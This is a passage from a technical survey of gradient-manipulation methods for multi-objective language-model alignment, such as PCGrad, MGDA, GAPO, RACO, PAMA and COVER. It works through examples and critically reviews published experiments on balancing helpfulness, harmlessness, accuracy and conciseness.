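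Yu and colleagues prove that a PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than a plain step under three conditions on the angle and lengths of the gradients, the curvature, and the step size. When the gradients are exactly opposed and unequal in length, and the loss surface curves upwards, the conditions reduce to a step size of at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a lower bound on the curvature. A plain step that long overshoots so far that it does not lower the total loss. PCGrad's step is zero in this case, so the theorem shows only that not moving is better than taking a plain step that is much too long.

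### Where the methods have room to work

The methods become useful once the gradients no longer lie on one line, and adding a second response to the batch is enough to achieve this. Suppose the objectives disagree about the first response, with advantages of 2 and −1, and agree about the second, with advantages of 0.5 each. If the two responses have perpendicular unit gradient directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, then $g_1 = 2u_1 + 0.5u_2$ and $g_2 = -u_1 + 0.5u_2$.

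| Method | Update | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $0.50u_1 + 0.50u_2$ | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| PCGrad, averaged | $0.21u_1 + 0.95u_2$ | +0.90 | +0.26 |
| MGDA | $0.50u_2$ | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | $0.18u_1 + 0.66u_2$ | +0.70 | +0.15 |

Averaging the gradients harms the second objective, which MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all avoid. MGDA leaves the probability of the disputed response unchanged and reinforces only the other response. PCGrad and CAGrad still make the disputed response more likely, but they reinforce the other response enough that the second objective improves over the whole batch. Under these two methods, a user who sends the first prompt is therefore more likely to get a response that the second objective scores below its baseline.

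Two objectives can both improve even when their labels conflict on every prompt in the batch. Chen and colleagues, who trained models to write good and concise summaries, give an example with two prompts and opposite DPO labels on both. The policy starts out neutral on the first prompt and already favours the second objective's choice on the second prompt. Moving the policy back towards the first objective's choice on the second prompt therefore lowers that objective's loss quickly (a slope of 1.76) and raises the other's slowly (0.24). On the first prompt the slopes are equal. Both overall losses therefore fall if the policy moves slightly towards the first objective's choice on the second prompt and towards the second objective's choice on the first. One CAGrad step lowers them from 1.41 and 0.41 to 1.39 and 0.39, although on each prompt one objective's loss still rises.

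Some developers choose preference pairs separately for each criterion. The objectives' batches then mostly contain different pairs, and their gradients can point in any direction. But if the same pair appears in two collections with opposite labels, one step pushes the policy towards the first response and a later step pushes it back. The gradients within each step may conflict little, because the opposing updates happen at different steps.

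Gradient manipulation can also help when several prompts share features, which is the case closest to ordinary multi-task learning. Suppose the helpfulness objective rewards answering "How to kill a python process", while the harmlessness objective penalises answering a question about killing a person. The two answers have unit directions $u_a$ and $u_b$, whose inner product is 0.5 because both prompts activate features for killing. Let $g_1 = 3u_a$ and $g_2 = -u_b$. The plain sum improves helpfulness by 7.5 and worsens harmlessness by 0.5. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other. The result is $3.5u_a - 2.5u_b$, which improves helpfulness by 6.75 and harmlessness by 0.75. Both can improve because the model learns to treat the two prompts differently, and no single response has to satisfy both objectives.

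This example depends on the gradients having different lengths. If two gradients are equally long and not exactly opposed, the PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad updates all point in the same direction as the plain average.

### GAPO

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies MGDA to reinforcement learning with several reward models. It computes a separate policy gradient for each reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

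Plain MGDA has two problems. A small step produces the same improvement in every objective with nonzero weight (+0.25 and +0.25 in the table), even if one is nearly optimized and another has barely improved. The objective with the shortest gradient also has the most influence on the update, and it is often the one that needs the least improvement.

GAPO therefore divides each gradient by a power of its length before solving the minimum-norm problem:

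$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

The output is a weighted average of these rescaled gradients. Each objective's improvement is now proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster. In the two-response example, the first objective improves 1.8 times as much as the second with $p = 1$ and 3.4 times as much with $p = 2$.

A gradient can also be long just because its reward has a wide scale. Multiplying all helpfulness scores by ten has no effect on the update when $p = 1$, but shifts the balance tenfold towards helpfulness when $p = 2$.

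On the opposed pair $2u$ and $-u$, GAPO still returns zero, because rescaling changes the lengths of the gradients but leaves them pointing in opposite directions. (PPO can give the tokens of one response different advantages, in which case the gradients need not be exactly opposed.)

Storing a full gradient for every objective would take several times the memory of the model, so Li and colleagues use the last layer's gradients instead. Each objective then needs only a short backward pass, and one full pass computes the combined update for all of them.

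The GAPO paper proves that a small step with its method improves every objective unless the policy is already Pareto stationary. The proof uses exact gradients for all parameters. The guarantee does not extend to objective weights computed from the last layer's gradients alone, since a combination of gradients that helps every objective in that layer may harm one in the layers below.

A variant called P-GAPO lets a user set the weights $\lambda_i$, and it replaces the minimum-norm problem with a weighted sum of the unit-length gradients. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the opposed pair gives $0.8u - 0.2u = 0.6u$, so P-GAPO can make an objective worse.

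### RACO

Chen and colleagues adapt CAGrad to DPO in a method called RACO, which needs no reward model. Its inputs are a batch of preference pairs labelled under each objective, and the user's weights $w_i$. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each objective's DPO loss, and the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Find correction weights $p_i$ as in CAGrad.
3. Cap each one at the user's weight: $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
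4. Update along $g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G/\|\tilde G\|$, where $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$.

The cap is there because CAGrad protects the worst-off objective even when the user gives it little weight. In the example with two prompts, the user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95, but CAGrad's correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the correction points partly against the user's weighted gradient, with a cosine of −0.46. Capping reduces the first correction weight to 0.05 and raises the cosine to +0.98.

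On a single pair with opposite labels, the cap has no effect because all the correction weight is on one objective, and capping that weight changes its size but not the direction of the correction. RACO then multiplies the weighted gradient by $1 - c$, as CAGrad does with the average gradient.

RACO needs one backward pass per objective. With two objectives, the correction weights come from a quadratic equation, so finding them costs almost nothing.

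Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a critical point of the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i L_i$, which is also Pareto stationary. Unlike MGDA's guarantee, this one depends on the user's weights. But plain gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same kind of guarantee, so any advantage RACO has must come from the path it takes or which critical point it reaches. The proof also assumes exact gradients, and they note that it does not cover the small random batches they use in practice.

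The RACO paper also proves that with two objectives, capping gives a better guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss per step than uncapped CAGrad. In the paper's example, RACO had the lowest weighted loss after one step. After 100 steps, however, plain gradient descent had reached the minimum of 0.20, while RACO was at 0.22 and CAGrad at 0.27.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, also work with DPO, but each objective has its own preference pairs. They build the pairs from UltraFeedback's ratings and keep a pair for an objective only if the two ratings on that objective differ. At every step, each objective's own batch gives a loss $L_i$ and a gradient $g_i$. The method then solves

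$$\min_c\; \Big\|\sum_i c_i\, \frac{g_i}{L_i}\Big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i c_i = 1$$

and updates along $\sum_i c_i g_i$. So the losses affect the weights, but the weights apply to the original gradients. An objective gets more weight if its gradient is short compared with its remaining loss, which is a rough sign that it is still far from its best value.

The cost is one backward pass per objective, four in this case, with no reward models and no sampling of responses during training.

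Vári-Kakas and colleagues support MGDA-Decoupled with a two-variable problem. It came within 0.01 of the best point in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA on unit-length gradients and 1,201 for the plain average. Standard MGDA stalled because it put nearly all its weight on the objective that was already satisfied. But both objectives are best at the same point, so the problem tests how well a method handles different scales, not how it handles conflicting objectives.

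They describe the method as finding a direction that improves every objective, but this is guaranteed only when the losses are equal, and they give no convergence theorem. If the losses in the two-response example are 0.7 and 0.35, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, and the update is $0.57u_1 + 0.50u_2$. This update worsens the second objective by 0.32, more than the plain average does.

On the opposed pair, the update is

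$$\frac{2(L_1 - L_2)}{L_1 + 2L_2}\, u$$

which is zero only if the losses are equal. Otherwise it helps the objective with the larger loss. MGDA-Decoupled thus does settle the disagreement, by moving the two losses closer together, and whether equal losses are a good compromise is a separate matter.

### PAMA

PAMA, from He and Maghsudi, chooses the objectives' weights from their advantages $A_i$ alone, without comparing gradients:

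$$\min_c\; \Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i c_i = 1$$

The solution is the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero. This average is zero if the advantages have mixed signs, and it equals the advantage with the smallest magnitude if they all have the same sign. MGDA would do exactly the same for one response that each objective scores as a whole.

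PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero before solving, a step He and Maghsudi introduce to make training more stable. The solution is then the lowest of the resulting advantages. When applied to each response separately, PAMA reinforces a response only if every objective scores it above the baseline.

Of the three answers to the Tylenol question, only the correction meets this condition, with advantages of +0.07, +0.23 and +0.30. PAMA would reinforce it with a strength of 0.07 and apply no direct update to the false list or the bare refusal, which become less likely only because the correction becomes more likely. This result is sensible, but it depends on the model sampling the correction. PAMA also never directly lowers the probability of a response, even one that every objective scores badly.

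PAMA takes one reward per objective and a baseline for each reward. The model learns to predict the baselines with small extra heads. PAMA needs only one backward pass, as in ordinary PPO. He and Maghsudi calculate that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, comparing all the gradients would take about $10^{12}$ operations, while PAMA would take about ten.

That comparison makes the older methods look worse than they are, because ordinary training of such a model uses about $10^{12}$ operations on a few dozen tokens. The older methods are demanding mainly because they need extra backward passes and enough memory for ten full gradients. According to He and Maghsudi, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad are infeasible for large language models, but Chen and colleagues ran their version of CAGrad on a model with 8 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues ran PCGrad on models of similar size.

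PAMA's theorem states that the method converges to a Pareto-stationary point if the losses are smooth, the rewards are bounded and the learning rate is small enough. But the theorem applies to the losses with negative advantages removed, not to the original rewards. If two objectives give a response advantages of −1 and −2, making it less likely would improve both, but PAMA does nothing. The proof also has a gap, because its lower bound on progress is zero for the objective with the lowest advantage and so doesn't show that the updates shrink to zero. A stricter limit on the learning rate might fix this.

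### Why a Pareto-stationary point may be a bad outcome

At a Pareto-stationary point, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. If the objectives are smooth, every Pareto-optimal point has this property, but some points that are not Pareto optimal have it too.

A policy is Pareto stationary if any single objective has a zero gradient, because all the weight can go on that objective. For example, if a model refuses every request and the safety reward gives every refusal the maximum score, the safety advantages are all zero, and so is the safety gradient. MGDA then stops, however unhelpful the policy is.

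This can also happen to a useful model, because a safety reward that nearly every response earns has no gradient in most groups. If MGDA handled each group separately, it would also prevent helpfulness from improving on those groups.

When two DPO losses use opposite labels for the same pair of responses, every policy is Pareto optimal, because any shift towards one response lowers one loss and raises the other. MGDA therefore leaves the policy where it started, which satisfies its guarantee. RACO with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 moves to the same compromise as the plain weighted sum, so the trade-off is set by the user's weights.

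Even a guarantee of full Pareto optimality would do little to determine which response the model gives. Suppose the only possible responses to the question about how thieves steal cars are the full instructions, the refusal and the safe partial answer. Without a KL penalty, any policy that always gives the same response is Pareto optimal, even if that response is the full instructions.

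## What experiments show about gradient manipulation in alignment

Papers that introduce a gradient-manipulation method usually report that it beats a weighted sum of the losses. In 2022 two groups repeated such comparisons in ordinary multi-task learning, set up the baselines more carefully, and found that most of the advantage disappeared. The experiments in alignment are newer, and their weighted sums may also have been poorly tuned.

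### The dispute over tuned weighted sums

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) compared the simplest baseline, the plain sum of the task losses, with MGDA, PCGrad and several other specialised methods. They trained the baseline with regularisation that is standard for single tasks, such as early stopping, dropout and a penalty on large weights. They chose each model on validation data and reported its score on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported the validation scores.

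No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum of task losses in image classification or reinforcement learning. On images of two overlapping digits, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped for all the methods. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly as regularisers, which would explain why they seem better than an under-regularised sum.

Xin and colleagues tuned the task weights instead. To trace the Pareto front for one pair of translation tasks, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine language mixtures and six learning rates. They deliberately used a small model so that the tasks would interfere, which should have favoured the specialised methods. For French and Chinese, MGDA, PCGrad and the other methods all produced results on the same front as the weighted sums. In most runs, these methods barely changed the task weights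 during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. For French and Romanian, they did worse than a weighted sum because they kept the weights nearly equal when the best weights were about 0.3 and 0.7.

Equal weights also did badly on CityScapes, a set of street photographs where the model labels objects and estimates depth. The labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best models gave the labelling loss a weight below 0.2. The two groups agree that the specialised methods add little but disagree about why. Xin and colleagues think each method just picks a different point on the same front. Kurin and colleagues reply that the two explanations are compatible, since changing the weights also affects how well a model generalises.

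Weak tuning can easily make one method look better than another. On CelebA, where the model recognises 40 attributes of faces, published error rates for MGDA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the methods differed much less, with error rates of 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. They also simulated the common practice of trying only three learning rates. In the translation experiments, changing which three rates were tried affected the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so repeating a run with several seeds is not enough to show that a new method is better.

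Computing separate gradients also cut training speed on the translation tasks from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at about the same speed and did better on both languages.

The main reply to the case for weighted sums is that finding good weights also takes many training runs. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums match or beat the specialised methods in many large experiments, and treats finding the weights as the remaining problem. Weighted sums do fall short in a known case, the undersized linear network of Hu and colleagues, where two gradient methods found balanced solutions that no choice of weights produces.

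Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question. Kurin and colleagues included it, but gave each task its own reward. Neither study had several objectives scoring the same response.

### RACO on summaries and safety questions

RACO adapts CAGrad to preference pairs. Chen and colleagues compared it with two baselines that also need no reward model: a weighted sum of DPO losses, and AMoPO, which adjusts the weights using the model's confidence in its own text. They trained each method with five weights on the first objective, from 0.2 to 0.8.

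The first test used the Reddit summaries with labels for quality and conciseness, and the models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each objective, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the trained model preferred the winner in 2,000 held-out pairs:

$$m_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

When the weights strongly favoured one objective, the baselines generally improved it at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front on both models.

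Both averages can rise only if the model gets better at the pairs on which the labels agree, about 40% of the data. On a pair with opposite labels, the two objectives' values are $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$, which always add up to 1, so no method can raise both. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on a weighted sum favouring quality learns from the conflicting pairs to prefer longer summaries, then applies this preference to pairs where the shorter summary is also the better one. RACO's correction would limit that side effect.

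These values are for existing summaries. In a second test, the models wrote their own summaries of 2,000 posts, and two scoring models rated them for quality and faithfulness to the post. RACO again had the better Pareto front, mainly when the weights were very unequal.

For BeaverTails, the safety dataset, Chen and colleagues trained four models with 4 billion parameters: Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one. By the scores of two reward models, RACO gave better trade-offs than the baselines. They also asked GPT-5.1 to compare answers directly, with instructions to put harmlessness first. The results varied with the weights and the model:

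| Weight on helpfulness | RACO's win rates against the baselines |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53% to 77% |
| 0.5 | 47% to 71% |
| 0.2 | 43% to 79% |

With a weight of 0.2 or 0.5, the instruction-tuned Gemma model lost slightly more often than it won against both baselines. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's priorities. When harmlessness has most of the weight, RACO gives up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness, a trade this judge does not reward.

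Many of these differences could also be due to chance. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, with a tie counted as half a win. With so few prompts, a win rate has to exceed about 61% to differ significantly from 50%, and only about a third of the win rates do.

The size of RACO's correction, $c$, also needed tuning. Chen and colleagues chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. The weighted sum is the case $c = 0$, so it has no correction to tune. A fair comparison would need an equally thorough search over the weighted sum's learning rate, since learning rate often mattered more than the choice of method in Xin and colleagues' experiments.

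### MGDA-Decoupled on four criteria

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small models on UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the dataset's highest-rated response to the same prompt. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

On Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 2.6 billion parameters, the overall net win rate was 13.8% before training. MGDA-Decoupled raised it by 2.3 points, and no other method's overall gain was statistically significant. The differences on single criteria were small:

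| Gemma-2-2b-it, net win rate | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| DPO on summed ratings | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| More weight on high losses (GroupDRO) | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| MGDA on unit-length gradients | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

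MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on each criterion. The significance tests compare each method only with the untrained model, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. MGDA on unit-length gradients, the idea behind GAPO, did no better than equal weights on any criterion.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, every method improved significantly on the starting model. MGDA-Decoupled gained 4.7 points overall and MGDA on unit-length gradients gained 4.1, although MGDA on unit-length gradients did better on three of the four criteria. MGDA-Decoupled again beat equal weights on all four, by up to 1.4 points. Winning all eight comparisons is some evidence for the method, even though the criteria are correlated. But Vári-Kakas and colleagues chose equal weights as a neutral baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether better weights would have done as well.

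The paper gives several reasons why the gains were small. Both models were already instruction-tuned and performed well, which left little room for improvement. The four criteria also share most of their responses and often agree, and the strong KL penalty pulls every objective's gradient towards the same reference model. It predicts larger gains for objectives that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. However, gains cannot keep growing with conflict, because when two criteria give opposite labels to the same pair, no direction improves both.

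### GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues tested GAPO by training Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They then scored the model's answers to test prompts from that dataset and to prompts from HH-RLHF. In the table, higher scores are better, and the two rewards are on different scales.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless |
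|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Adaptive reward weights (Fast RL) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

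The single-reward runs confirm that the objectives conflict, since the model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. MGDA still improved both objectives, so opposed gradients on individual responses did not stop it from making progress across whole batches. GAPO did better than MGDA on both objectives, and with $p = 1$ it raised the share of harmless answers on PKU-SafeRLHF from about 80% to 84%.

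Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B already nearly met the limit on harm, so the method quickly reduced the weight on harmlessness. If so, the small improvement is due to where the limit was set and provides little evidence about gradient methods.

The experiments used the same reward models for training and testing, which favours methods that exploit those models' errors. As a check, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. GAPO with $p = 1$ again beat Safe RLHF. It also clearly beat GAPO with $p = 2$, although the two had similar reward-model scores on HH-RLHF.

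The table doesn't include a weighted sum with fixed weights, which Li and colleagues compared only with P-GAPO, the variant that follows the user's weights. P-GAPO was mostly better when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO is itself a weighted sum of unit-length gradients, so the comparison was between fixed weights and weights that change with the gradients' lengths. Li and colleagues tested only four settings of each method, so a finer search might narrow the gap.

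Some systems use gradient surgery as one of several components. The method in *CoCoA* (2026), which adapts a model's answers to different cultures, includes a variant of PCGrad to guard against interference. According to the paper, the improvement does not come from that step.

### Nine algorithms on the same tasks

Lu and Jiang ran a much broader comparison of nine existing algorithms and their own, COVER. Five of the nine combine the rewards before computing a gradient: equal fixed weights, dynamic reward weighting, PAMA, a Lagrangian method that sets limits on some objectives, and smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its ideal value. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) come from work on balancing gradients or losses. The comparison did not include PCGrad or CAGrad.

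The main task was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which 300 were used for training and 100 for testing. Simple rules scored each response 0 or 1 for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response was accurate if its final answer was correct, and clear if it marked the final answer and showed visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". It was concise if it was shorter than the average of all responses sampled so far in training. These rules avoid the errors of model judges, but they only roughly measure what a reader would call clear or concise.

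Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if an objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improved. With ten methods and three models, there were 30 runs:

| Model | Runs with interference |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 1 of 10 |

Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19 cases. On the Qwen2.5 base model, only COVER and PAMA avoided a drop, and PAMA did only because it never learned the task. MGDA had the largest drop of all, 0.42 from its peak accuracy. On Qwen3, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. PAMA again learned nothing, and equal weights produced the only case of interference, a loss of 0.20.

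The more elaborate methods, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, all avoided that fall, but this result comes from one run. It disappeared when Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, which uses clipping, instead of an algorithm that doesn't. Equal weights then did as well as COVER on Qwen3. Of the 30 GRPO runs, 20 or 21 showed interference (the paper gives both counts), and again all but one of those were on the Qwen2.5 models.

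To find out how much of the fall came from combining objectives, they also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on each objective alone:

| Training objective | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

The model trained only on accuracy met the clarity rule 89% of the time, so those two objectives are easy to satisfy together. Accuracy mainly conflicts with length. The conciseness rule makes this conflict worse than necessary because it compares each answer with the average length, which falls as answers get shorter. A fixed limit, such as the 4,000 tokens in the GDPO experiments, stops rewarding shorter answers once the model meets the limit. Some of the interference may therefore be specific to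 this conciseness rule.

### Fixed weights against gradient methods on IFEval

Lu and Jiang also tried several sets of fixed weights with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions. They measured "helpfulness" only by length, up to 150 words.

| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |
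| Fixed weights of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20 | 0.612 | 0.993 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 0.541 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.485 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| GradNorm | 0.675 | 0.921 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.961 |
| Lagrangian | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 |
| Dynamic reward weighting | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.899 |
| COVER | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.890 |

The weights in the second row nearly match MGDA on helpfulness and conciseness and score higher on instruction following, 0.612 against 0.541. FAMO is 0.03 better on conciseness but 0.13 worse on instruction following. Lu and Jiang chose these weights to test COVER, not to compete with MGDA, and a modest change from equal weights was enough to produce these results. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in translation, and here it appears with three rewards on one response.

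Two methods failed outright. Tchebycheff scalarisation ended up producing single-token answers, and PAMA produced answers of the maximum length. Lu and Jiang count PAMA among the methods already shown to work for alignment, so its failure here may be partly due to the settings they used.

### COVER

COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) turns the covariance law into a way of setting weights. For each objective $m$, it measures the covariance between that objective's reward and the weight that the update gives each response, which is roughly the response's advantage. It keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ and compares this with a target $c_m^*$:

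$$u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda \max(c_m^* - \bar c_m,\, 0), \qquad \lambda_m = e^{u_m}$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the weight of objective $m$, and $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast the weight changes. An objective whose covariance is below the target gains weight, and no objective's own weight falls. The method doesn't need separate gradients, so it adds almost no computation to training.

On MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5 base model, COVER's benefit depended on setting the covariance target for accuracy far above the normal range of 0.05 to 0.16. Targets inside that range changed little. With a target of 0.40, final accuracy averaged 0.435 over three runs, compared with 0.358 for equal weights, and accuracy fell 0.101 from its peak instead of 0.149. However, answers lengthened from 116 to 189 tokens and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, so COVER traded some conciseness for accuracy.

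When the covariance never reaches its target, COVER raises the weight at every step. In this run, accuracy's share of the total weight climbed from 33% to 74%. COVER then acts more like a schedule that gradually shifts weight to accuracy than a controller that responds to problems, and a simpler schedule might do as well. The evidence that its timing matters comes from IFEval, where the model followed 71.4% of the instructions with COVER and 67.6% when Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at COVER's own averages. Equal weights gave 69.3% with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, so COVER's advantage over them is within the noise.

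The results on other tasks were mixed:

- **Coding (MBPP).** COVER reduced the fall in the share of programs that pass their tests from 0.141 to 0.090. Conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864.
- **School mathematics (GSM8K).** Equal weights already worked. COVER kept raising the weight on accuracy after it had levelled off, and accuracy ended at 0.830 instead of 0.848.
- **Summaries (XSum).** Coverage of the reference summary collapsed to 0.05 with or without COVER. Nearly half of it had gone within ten steps, when the weight on coverage had hardly changed.
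- **Safety prompts (PKU-SafeRLHF).** Harmlessness started at 0.999 and could not improve. COVER still multiplied its weight by almost seven.

The safety result shows a weakness in using covariance to detect neglected objectives. When every response satisfies an objective, its reward has almost no variance, so its covariance is close to zero, as it is for a neglected objective. COVER therefore gives extra weight to both. This did no harm here because a constant reward has no effect on the update, but the extra weight would matter if a few harmful responses appeared later.

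COVER was less predictable on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. With equal weights, final accuracy averaged 0.299, with a standard deviation of 0.212 across three runs. A target of 0.10 gave 0.449 with much less variation, but 0.20 gave 0.276. The target of 0.40, which worked best on the small model, gave 0.401, though accuracy dropped sharply at times during training. A developer would have to search for the right target for each model, just as they would for weights.

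### Why the model mattered more than the algorithm

On the Qwen2.5 models, methods as different as MGDA and equal weights lost accuracy, while on Qwen3 nearly all the methods kept it. The cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative, so gradient conflict does not explain this. PCGrad changes gradients only when their cosine is negative, so it would probably have behaved much like equal weights if Lu and Jiang had included it.

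They offer a theoretical explanation for the difference between models, based on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Let $V$ be the expected combined score on a prompt and $V^*$ its best possible value. The condition requires that, for some positive $\mu$,

$$\tfrac12 \|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

The gradient then cannot vanish while the score is still below its best value, so training cannot stall at a poor compromise. Under several assumptions, Lu and Jiang show that the inequality holds with

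$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\, s\, \gamma - 2B\sigma_{\max}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the best response, $s$ is that response's combined score and $B$ is a bound on the scores. The constant $\gamma$ is larger when the gradients of the response's tokens reinforce one another, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly a change of parameters can alter the model's token scores. Two models can differ in $p$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, so the same algorithm might converge on one and stall on the other.

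This explanation of the results is weak. $p$ is the probability of one exact text, so if a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, $p$ is about 0.00003. Unless $\gamma$ is enormous, $\mu$ is then negative and the inequality guarantees nothing for either Qwen3 or Qwen2.5. Lu and Jiang could not check this because calculating the quantities for a real model takes too much computation, and a training method they based on an approximation brought no gains. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the combined score, which can rise while accuracy falls.

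Answer length tracks the results better. Lu and Jiang trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using equal weights or dynamic weighting. Four of them shortened their answers to about 100 tokens, and all four lost accuracy. For example, Ministral-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.51 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.50 to 0.38. Qwen3-8B shortened its answers only from about 1,900 tokens to 650, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Among the Qwen3-1.7B runs, answers shrank to about 210 tokens only in the one with interference.

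This suggests that the objectives interfere when the length reward pushes answers below the length a model needs to solve the problem. No answer can then be both short and correct, so reweighting the objectives can only favor one over the other. It is still unexplained why Qwen3 kept its longer answers under the same rewards. Size alone is not the reason, since accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, while most methods kept their accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a quarter as large.

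## Scoring marked parts of a response

The conflict between short and correct answers concerns the whole response, but many conflicts between objectives concern only part of it. One sentence may be useful and the next false, and if each sentence has its own score, training can encourage the first and discourage the second.

### One advantage per token

Suppose objective $i$ gives token $t$ its own advantage $A_{i,t}$. The gradient of that objective on the response is

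$$g_i = \sum_t A_{i,t}\, v_t, \qquad v_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v_t$ is the direction that makes token $t$ more likely after the text before it. If every token has the same advantage, this is the whole-response case, and all the objectives' gradients lie on one line. If the advantages differ between tokens, the gradients can point in different directions, and their inner product is

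$$\langle g_1, g_2\rangle = \sum_t A_{1,t}A_{2,t}\,\|v_t\|^2 + \sum_{s \ne t} A_{1,s}A_{2,t}\,\langle v_s, v_t\rangle$$

The first sum covers the tokens that both objectives score. If one objective rewards a token and the other penalises it, that token adds a negative term, so the objectives still conflict over that token. If the objectives share no scored tokens, the first sum is zero, leaving only the overlap between the directions of different tokens.

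For example, a user asks when the Titanic sank and where it had sailed from. The model answers: "It sank on 15 April 1912. It had sailed from Liverpool." The first sentence is useful and true, but the second is false because the ship sailed from Southampton. If the whole answer gets +1 for helpfulness and −1 for honesty, the total is zero, so the answer produces no update to the model.

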